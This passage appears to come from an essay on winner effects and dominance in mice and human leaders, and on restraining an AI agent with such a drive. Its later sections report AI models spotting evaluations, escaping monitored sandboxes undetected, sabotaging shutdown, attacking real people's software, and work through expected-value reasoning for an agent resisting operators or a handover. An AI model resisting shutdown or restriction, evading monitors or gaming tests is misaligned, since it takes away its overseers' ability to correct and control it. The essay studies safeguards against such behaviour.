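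After the two weeks without fights, the winners spent more time at the partition near their neighbor than before the break, a sign of aggressive motivation. They also spent more time on hostile behavior when they could fight again. *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity* reports a similar experiment with 21 days of wins, in which the average time spent attacking rose from 27 seconds before the break to 60 seconds after it, and the average delay before the first attack fell from 113 seconds to 42.

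None of the four update rules predicts this. During a break, the score stays the same under fixed steps and surprise, and falls under both kinds of fading. So either the drive grew without any wins, or the break removed something that had been holding the behavior back. For example, if daily fights had made the mice tired or used to their opponents, a drive of 5 might have produced only 3 units of aggression before the break and all 5 after two weeks of rest.

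Isolation is another possible cause. Male mice often become more aggressive when they live alone, and researchers routinely isolate them to produce this effect. The winners had spent two weeks next to a male they could not reach. Both experiments compared winners before and after the break, so they cannot separate the effects of missing fights and of going two weeks without physical contact. A group of males that spent the same two weeks behind a partition without having won first would help separate the two.

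Mutovina, Sapronova and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged Aggressive Experience Accelerates Resolution of Inflammation*, followed 46 male mice of an aggressive strain as each fought a weaker male daily for 30 days. The study was mainly about the immune system, but the researchers also tested how the mice treated a moving rival and an anesthetized one. They then sorted the mice statistically into three groups by how soon they attacked and for how long.

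| Group | Share of mice | Attacks on a moving rival | Attacks on an anesthetized rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low aggression | 24% | Decreased | Stayed rare |
| Non-pathological aggressors | 40% | Stayed frequent | Stayed rare |
| Pathological aggressors | 36% | Stayed frequent | Increased |

Over an unbroken run of wins, aggression declined in some mice, leveled off in others and escalated in the rest. The low-aggression mice were still dominant. They still attacked if the rival provoked them, but they eased off when it submitted. They may have learned that they no longer needed to attack.

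The pathological aggressors show how a drive might keep growing while one measure of it stays level. They attacked moving rivals often from the start, and these attacks did not increase significantly, but they became more and more willing to attack a mouse that posed no threat. Attacks on non-threatening mice were still above their starting level after about ten days without fights.

However, the pathological aggressors attacked the anesthetized male more than the other groups did from the first test, so temperament must explain part of the difference. Sorting the mice by aggression also guaranteed that the groups would differ in it, and the real variation may be more gradual than three groups suggest. The experiment did not include similar males that sometimes lost, so it cannot show how much of the escalation came from winning.

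### Tolerance and withdrawal

Kudryavtseva and colleagues compare the mice that won repeatedly to people with an addiction. In their view, winning activates the brain's own opioids, chemicals that act like morphine, but the brain becomes less sensitive to them over time, and the mice suffer a kind of withdrawal when the fights stop. *Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* makes the same comparison by taking a description of drug addiction and replacing "drugs" with "aggression".

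This is right only if winning is rewarding, and there is good evidence that it is. In *An appetite for aggressive behavior*, male and female rats came to prefer the compartment where they had won fights. A drug that blocks dopamine signaling eliminated the preference.

Evidence for tolerance comes from drugs that stop reducing aggression as males gain fighting experience. Naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduces aggression in males with little fighting experience but not in those with a long history of it. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, works after two days of fighting but not after 20. But the drugs would also stop working if an established habit of attacking no longer depended on opioids or dopamine, as seems to happen with dopamine in the septum, and such a habit would not cause withdrawal.

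The genetic evidence is also inconclusive. Kudryavtseva and colleagues compared gene activity in the nucleus accumbens of winners with that of mice that had not fought. Activity differed in 2,629 genes right after the 20 days of fighting, but in only 1,111 after the break, so most of the region's gene activity was returning to normal while aggression was rising. Some genes for dopamine and opioid receptors did become more active after the break, as the researchers would expect if those genes contribute to a relapse. But the study had only six mice per group and thousands of genes to choose from, so this finding needs to be tested in further experiments.

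Tolerance would give an agent a reason to fight more as the reward from each win shrinks. Under the surprise rule, a routine win teaches the agent nothing new but is as enjoyable as before, whereas tolerance makes the win itself less satisfying. Suppose an agent seeks one unit of satisfaction a day, and each win initially provides one unit. The agent needs one win a day at first, two if tolerance halves the satisfaction from each win, and ten if tolerance reduces it by 90%. If the extra wins increase its tolerance further, the number of contests can keep growing.

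All these mice also lacked normal rivals. In the Kudryavtseva experiments, the winners met males that had already lost, so they never risked defeat. The cage measured 28 by 14 centimeters, which left a beaten mouse nowhere to flee. If a winner attacked fiercely for three minutes, the researchers lowered the partition to protect the loser. Kudryavtseva and colleagues think that such behavior depends above all on a social environment without punishment. The results may therefore reflect dominance without opposition more than success itself, which makes them less relevant to wild animals but more relevant to an agent that nobody can beat.

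### A machine that never loses

Nobody seems to have tested how an artificial agent with a copied dominance circuit behaves over a long run of wins, so what follows is inference from the mouse studies, the models and how learning algorithms work.

Some common algorithms would make the agent's aggression level off. The policy-gradient agent described earlier, which earns 5 points when it attacks and its rival yields, follows the surprise rule with p as its chance of attacking instead of its chance of winning. After 100 successful attacks, it attacks 98% of the time, and this rate cannot exceed 100%.

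Learned values would level off too. In the earlier example, one win over another machine raised the value of confronting a machine to 0.2 and that of confronting a human operator to 0.1. With further wins over machines, these values would approach 1 and 0.5 and stop there, because the drive never supplies more than 1 unit of reward. They would not come down by themselves, so the agent would stay more inclined to confront its operator than it was at the beginning.

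Artificial agents may also lack the forgetting that limits winner effects in many animals. A neural network's weights do not fade while it is idle. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each training step, resembles proportional fading, but it operates only during training.

Even if engineers added fading, a machine might compete so often that fading hardly mattered. With 10% fading per day and 1,000 wins a day, the score in the fading example would settle at about 4,700 instead of 5. So a drive with a theoretical ceiling can still grow far beyond anything its designers tested.

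### Confidence without a stronger drive

An agent can become more domineering just because it expects to win. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of value by winning rank over a rival and loses 9 if defeated. It benefits from entering the contest only if its chance of winning is above 90%. Under the surprise rule, an agent with 10 wins estimates its chance against an average rival at 83% and stays out, while an agent with 100 wins estimates 98% and enters. The second agent appears to want dominance more, but both value rank equally.

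Engineers could distinguish greater confidence from a stronger drive by testing how much the agent would trade for a guaranteed win. An agent that had only grown more confident would still trade at most 1 unit, because confidence doesn't matter when the result is certain. If its drive had doubled, it would trade up to 2 units.

Confidence from an unbroken record can be accurate for contests like those in the record and badly wrong for others. Suppose an agent has won 1,000 negotiations with other software and expects to win 99.8% of the time. It then considers resisting its operators' attempt to restrict it, and treats this as another contest with the same stakes, in which it gains 1 unit if it wins and loses 9 if it doesn't. It expects to gain 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 9, or about 0.98 units. If its true chance of winning is 30%, it will lose an average of 6 units, and it had no past errors from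 which to learn that its estimate was too high.

In the simulations in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, top-ranked animals made a similar mistake. They stayed confident when they met strangers of equal strength, fought hard and took more damage than lower-ranked animals in the same position.

### Escalation or a plateau?

The best evidence for escalation comes from mice. More than a third of the males in the 30-day study increasingly attacked a helpless target, and the 20-day winners were more aggressive after a break than before it. According to NYU Langone's account of the dopamine research, the more clashes a mouse won, the more fights it later started. An artificial agent could escalate for other reasons too, though these are inferences. It might never forget, it might keep finding stronger rivals that make each win surprising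 again, and if its designers copied the reward system closely enough, it might develop tolerance and seek bigger victories.

One argument for leveling off is that 64% of the males in the 30-day study did not escalate in either test, although they kept winning against weak opponents. Prediction errors shrink as wins become routine, and an agent that already attacks at every opportunity cannot attack more often. Rivals may also stop resisting, and if they all yield immediately, the agent can keep its rank by making threats or doing nothing, much as the low-aggression mice did.

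An agent that learns from prediction errors and has a fixed drive seems more likely to level off than to escalate, as long as its rivals stay much the same. Its confidence and taste for confrontation would rise quickly at first, then very slowly, and stay high. The case for escalation is much stronger if winning can change the drive itself. The four update rules would then apply to the reward the agent gets from dominating others. That reward would grow without limit under three of them, though more and more slowly under the surprise rule.

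## Defeats, term limits and rotation as brakes

A brake can act at several points in the loop. A defeat may lower a dominant individual's score, a term limit stops the run of wins, and a frank adviser or an independent board can keep confidence from turning into action. Researchers have tested defeat mostly in rodents. They have studied term limits and boards in governors, mayors and chief executives, but rarely measured hubris in those studies.

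### Making a dominant mouse lose

Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, made top-ranked mice lose without a fight. They blocked the tube behind a lower-ranked cage-mate, which could then only push forward until the top mouse backed out. After ten such losses a day for four days, the top mice had dropped to third or fourth place in their groups of four.

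The demoted mice's cage-mates had been winning throughout, so a winner effect in the cage-mates could explain part of the drop in rank. But the demoted mice also lost more often to mice from other cages and spent less time in the warm corner of a cold cage. Mice that walked through the empty tube just as often did not change in either test.

The demoted mice also seemed depressed. They floated motionless for longer when placed in water, and they lost some of their preference for sugar water. The difference in floating was still there two weeks later. Top mice that lost just as often to stronger mice that usually beat them showed neither sign, and neither did mice that a mechanical stopper pushed out of the tube. Unexpected defeat apparently caused the changes. Recordings from the lateral habenula, a small brain region that responds to disappointment, are consistent with this. The region reacted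 strongly when a former inferior pushed the mouse back, and hardly at all when a known superior did.

When the team quieted the habenula during the forced losses, the mice showed fewer signs of depression but still fell in rank. Engineers who want defeats to restrain an artificial agent might therefore not need to copy the low mood that follows defeat in mice. But the low mood can add to the fall in rank. Stimulating the habenula made high-ranking mice retreat and lose, so losses can also lead to more losses.

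The demotion was reversible. Fan and colleagues took mice that had been demoted after forty losses and stimulated their prefrontal cortex so that they won ten contests. Most of the mice regained their rank.

In *Perturbations in the microbiota-gut-brain axis shaped by social status loss*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with 13 top mice. Ten became subordinate and only one clearly kept first place. Among seven mice that had received antibiotics to remove their gut bacteria, only two became subordinate. With so few animals, that difference could be luck, but the same defeats do not affect every animal equally.

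Another experiment suggests that the brain handles defeat and victory separately. Researchers in Okinawa matched top mice against top mice from other cages, and the losers then fell in rank in their own cages. Asian Scientist's *Why Your Brain Feels Losses More Deeply Than Wins* (2026) reports that removing one type of cell from the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in changing strategy, abolished this loser effect. Low-ranking mice without these cells still rose in rank after a win. An artificial system that copied only the circuit for winning would therefore become more dominant after wins but not less dominant after losses.

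### When defeat fails or backfires

Some dominant animals are little affected by a defeat. In *Activity of a vmPFC-DRN Pathway Corresponds With Resistance to Acute Social Defeat*, Grizzell, Clarity and colleagues (2020) let pairs of male hamsters meet almost daily for about two weeks, until one in each pair was firmly dominant. They then put each hamster in the cage of a larger, aggressive stranger. Eight of nine dominants fought back, compared with two of eight hamsters with no rank and none of ten subordinates. The researchers examined the animals' brains soon afterward, so they could not see whether the defeat lowered dominance later. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, however, dominants had shown fewer lasting effects of defeat than other hamsters.

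Fan and colleagues' mice, by contrast, tended to react worse to losing the longer they had been dominant, although this was only a trend. Choi and colleagues describe a similar conflict between studies of chronic defeat. One team found dominant mice more vulnerable than subordinates, and another found them more resilient.

The choice of opponent may explain part of the conflict. The hamsters lost to a bigger stranger in the stranger's territory, while the mice lost to cage-mates they had always beaten. Under the surprise rule from the previous section, an agent with 100 wins has a score of 3.9. Losing to a rival with a score of 5 lowers it by 0.12, because that loss was expected, compared with 0.5 for losing to a rival with a score of −3.

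Defeat can also make an animal more aggressive toward weaker ones. In *Acute social defeat during adolescence promotes long-lasting aggression*, Mojahed, Adjei and colleagues (2024) kept adolescent male mice alone for four weeks, then put each one in the cage of a larger male, which attacked it, for ten minutes. A week later, these mice spent more time attacking a younger male than did mice that had been put in an empty cage. Quieting part of the medial amygdala during the defeat prevented most of the increase. None of these mice had been dominant beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that a leader who lost power would react the same way.

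A loss seems most likely to lower an animal's dominance when it is unexpected, repeated and inflicted by rivals the animal will meet again. It has less effect when the opponent is obviously stronger, and later wins can reverse the effect. If the animal is isolated, a single violent defeat can raise its dominance instead.

A little evidence of the same kind exists for executives. Adam Kolasinski and Xu Li, in *Can Strong Boards and Trading Their Own Firm's Stock Help CEOs Make Better Decisions?* (2013), found that overconfident CEOs made better acquisitions after personally losing money trading their own company's shares. Viktor Orbán is a less encouraging example from politics, since he used "we" more after losing two elections than before.

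### Limits on time in power

A term limit stops the process after a set number of wins without changing the loop gain, so its value depends on how the dominance score builds up. With proportional fading, a limit of ten wins would prevent only a third of the score's eventual rise. If each win instead adds a fixed amount, the same limit would prevent 90% of the rise that 100 wins would bring.

Of the five leaders whom Owen and Davidson diagnosed with hubris syndrome, only Thatcher and Blair served more than eight years. An eight-year limit would have removed Thatcher in May 1987, before the poll tax, and Blair in May 2005, two years after the invasion of Iraq. The invasion is central to Owen's case against both Blair and Bush. Bush, who was subject to an eight-year limit, ordered it in his third year.

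Nobody appears to have tested whether term limits reduce hubris. Economists have measured how limits affect performance, and American governors are useful for this because the rules differ between states. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose, 2011) compared governors in the same term of office who could run again with those who could not. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. Re-elected governors also did better than first-term governors who faced the same rule about running again. Experience may explain that, or voters may have voted out the worst governors.

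Term limits have two drawbacks. They remove the incentive to please voters, and they remove people who have learned the job. Losing the incentive can increase corruption. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used audits of Brazilian municipalities chosen by lottery, and found that mayors who could run again stole or misused 27% less money than mayors in their last permitted term.

But long tenure also has drawbacks. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (2017), Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci compared Italian towns where the mayor barely won another term with towns where the mayor barely lost. This comes close to assigning tenure at random, which no study of hubris has done. Where the mayor stayed, fewer firms bid for public contracts, the town paid more, and the same local firms won repeatedly. The most likely reason is that officials and contractors had grown too friendly.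 These effects could justify a term limit even if power never changed anyone's personality.

The best length of tenure also depends on the industry. Andrew Henderson, Danny Miller and Donald Hambrick followed 98 CEOs of food companies and 228 of computer companies in *How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (2006). In the food industry, performance improved with tenure and declined only for the few CEOs who stayed more than 10 to 15 years. In the computer industry, CEOs performed best when they started. Outdated knowledge explains this difference better than hubris, which would not obviously develop faster among computer executives.

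Term limits also fail when leaders evade them. Mila Versteeg and colleagues found in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) that about a third of the presidents who had reached their term limit since 2000 tried to stay in office. Most tried to amend the constitution, and hardly any simply ignored it. When an attempt failed, it was usually because of popular resistance rather than a court. Leaders can also rule through someone else. Alabama barred George Wallace from a second consecutive term as governor, so his wife Lurleen ran in 1966 and won, and he remained in charge.

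Domineering leaders are probably more likely than others to try to evade term limits. Suppose 20% of leaders are domineering, and that 80% of these try to stay, compared with 20% of the others. About a third of all leaders would then try, as in the survey, and half of those would be domineering. Term limits would therefore be less effective on domineering leaders, who need them most.

### Rotation and ostracism in Athens

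Classical Athens went much further than term limits. It filled most offices by lot for one year, so the people who held them had no election victory to build on. A citizen could sit on the Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business, only twice in his life. The councillor who presided over the city's affairs held the position for a single day and night and could never hold it again.

The Athenians made an exception where they thought skill mattered most. They elected their ten generals and let them serve repeatedly, and Pericles held the post for about 15 years in a row. They could use ostracism to remove people who still became too powerful. Once a year the assembly could decide to hold a vote in which citizens scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery. If at least 6,000 voted, the man named most often had to leave for ten years, though he kept his property and citizenship.

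Ostracism could interrupt a career without a crime and with little other loss to the person removed. Politicians could also use it against their rivals. Archaeologists found about 190 sherds bearing Themistocles' name in a single well, written by only about 14 people, so his opponents had evidently prepared votes to hand out. In about 443 BC ostracism removed Pericles' main rival, who had been restraining him, and Pericles' long run of generalships followed.

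### Toe-holders and boards

Owen puts much of his hope in a "toe-holder", a trusted person who keeps a leader grounded. His model is Louis Howe, a former journalist who advised Franklin Roosevelt for more than 20 years and was famously rude to him. Clementine Churchill did something similar in June 1940, when she wrote to her husband that he was "not as kind" as he used to be and warned that his manner would make his colleagues dislike him.

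One such person can greatly change what a leader hears. In the earlier example, seven advisers who each had a 10% chance of speaking up would all stay silent 48% of the time. Adding one who speaks up 90% of the time cuts this to 5%. But this only helps if the leader listens, and the leader can usually dismiss the adviser.

The evidence that toe-holders work is anecdotal. Howe died in April 1936, and in February 1937 Roosevelt launched his disastrous plan to add friendly judges to the Supreme Court. But Roosevelt had also won a landslide in November 1936, which may explain the plan better than Howe's absence does. The timing of William Whitelaw's departure leaves the same doubt about Thatcher.

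The evidence on company boards is better. Kolasinski and Li found that strong, independent boards helped overconfident CEOs avoid bad acquisitions. In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (2015), Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda studied the American reforms of 2002 and 2003, which tightened financial controls and required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Afterward, overconfident CEOs invested less, took less risk and made better acquisitions. The CEOs had not chosen these reforms, which came from outside their companies.

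Neither result means that the CEOs became humbler. A board can block a bad deal even if the CEO still thinks it was a good one. A board is therefore useful against hubris whatever causes it, but only while that board is in place.

### Real and staged losses for an artificial agent

The counterpart of forced loss is training in which the agent sometimes loses. Game-playing systems already train this way when they play against copies of themselves, since equally strong copies each win about half the time. How much such training would help after a long run of wins depends on the update rule. In the table, a loss is assumed to subtract what a win would have added, except under the surprise rule, where it subtracts 0.5 × p.

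| Rule | Score after 1,000 wins | Losses in a row needed to return to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fading | 5 | 7 |
| Surprise | 6.2 | About 15 |
| Capped fading | 201 | About 250 |
| Fixed steps | 500 | 1,000 |

Under the surprise rule, occasional losses would be enough to stop the growth. If the agent loses 5% of its contests against average rivals, its expected chance of winning settles at about 95%, which is accurate. Under fixed steps, the same losses would slow the growth by only a tenth.

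An unbeatable agent loses only if someone rigs the loss, and it may notice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence about this in December 2026. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

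A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. In Anthropic's audits, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

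If an agent that learns from rewards can recognize staged losses, they could have no effect on how it behaves in real contests. Suppose confronting a rival brings a reward of 1 in real contests and −1 in staged ones, and the two are equally common. If the agent cannot tell them apart, it learns to value confrontation at about 0. If it can tell them apart, it learns to value confrontation at 1 in real contests and −1 in staged ones, so it would back down only in the staged ones.

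The agent might also explain away real losses, as people do when they blame bad luck. An agent that wins 80% of its contests but dismisses nine out of ten losses as staged would come to expect to win about 98% of the time. No experiment has tested this, but current models can misjudge what is real in ways that suit them. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

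Staged losses could also backfire. The policy-gradient agent described earlier became slightly more likely to attack after it gave way to an attacker and was penalized for it. An agent trained on many such losses might learn to attack first.

### Resets, fixed terms and handover

Engineers can restore an AI agent to a saved earlier state, which nobody can do with a prime minister. This reverses a lasting change as easily as a temporary one. Pausing the agent would not have the same effect, because its weights do not change while it is idle, and some mice even fought harder after two weeks without fights.

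A full reset also erases skill, much as a term limit removes experienced governors. Engineers could try to reset only the learned value of winning, but they would have to find it first, and in a large neural network it may overlap with other knowledge. They would also have to remove it from the agent's notes and conversation logs. If the drive remains, the escalation starts again with the next win. Resetting after every 20 wins would keep the score at or below 10 under fixed steps, but even frequent resets would help less under the surprise rule, because most of the rise comes early.

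A fixed term of authority would remove the agent's powers without changing how it thinks. Its access to accounts, machines or weapons could expire on a set date unless a person renewed it. This is sturdier in one way than a constitutional limit, which relies on a president to step down, because the agent loses its access if nobody acts. But it works only while the agent cannot renew its own access.

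The successor matters too. Handing authority to a copy with the same weights changes as little as electing Lurleen Wallace did. A differently trained system would be a real change, unless it learned from its predecessor during the handover. In the Chicken Coop experiment, newcomers that trained alongside just two veterans mostly reproduced the old pecking order.

A term limit may also give an agent with a dominance drive its strongest reason to rebel. Suppose the agent would lose 9 units if it lost a contest, as in the earlier example, but would keep a position worth 100 units if it successfully resisted a handover. It would then gain on average from resisting if its chance of success were above about 8%, compared with 90% for an ordinary contest. Shorter terms would not help much if one successful act of resistance could make the agent's authority permanent.

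Language models that were not designed to seek dominance have already interfered with attempts to stop them. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed not to.

A monitor would be the machine equivalent of a toe-holder or a board. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. Unlike Howe, the monitor need not depend on the agent's goodwill, but it must be able to notice what the agent is doing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

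In one of the institute's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alarm 45% of the time, or in about 16% of all runs. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, so it would still be worth having, especially if resisting a handover were complicated.

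### Leaving the drive out

All these measures try to contain a drive to win that engineers would have had to build into the agent. Leaving the drive out is simpler than containing it, and easier than deleting it later, once the agent has learned from it. Without a reward for winning as such, the runaway versions of the update rules would have nothing to increase, and no one would need to stage convincing defeats for a system that is good at spotting tests.

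The argument against leaving out the drive for status is that it may not be separable from better motives. If status-seeking and honesty share an approval reward, as Byrnes suggests, removing that reward could make the agent less decent. Engineers might then have to keep the reward and watch for a desire for rank developing from it. They could still leave out any direct reward for another individual's submission, since none of the benefits Byrnes hopes for seems to require one.

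Leaving out the drive would not make an agent harmless either. The apple-gathering agents learned to shoot their rivals even though they got no reward for winning, and the models that resisted shutdown were only trying to finish a task. Independent monitors and authority that expires would help against both behaviors. Staged defeats are harder to justify, because their main purpose would be to weaken a drive the agent did not need.
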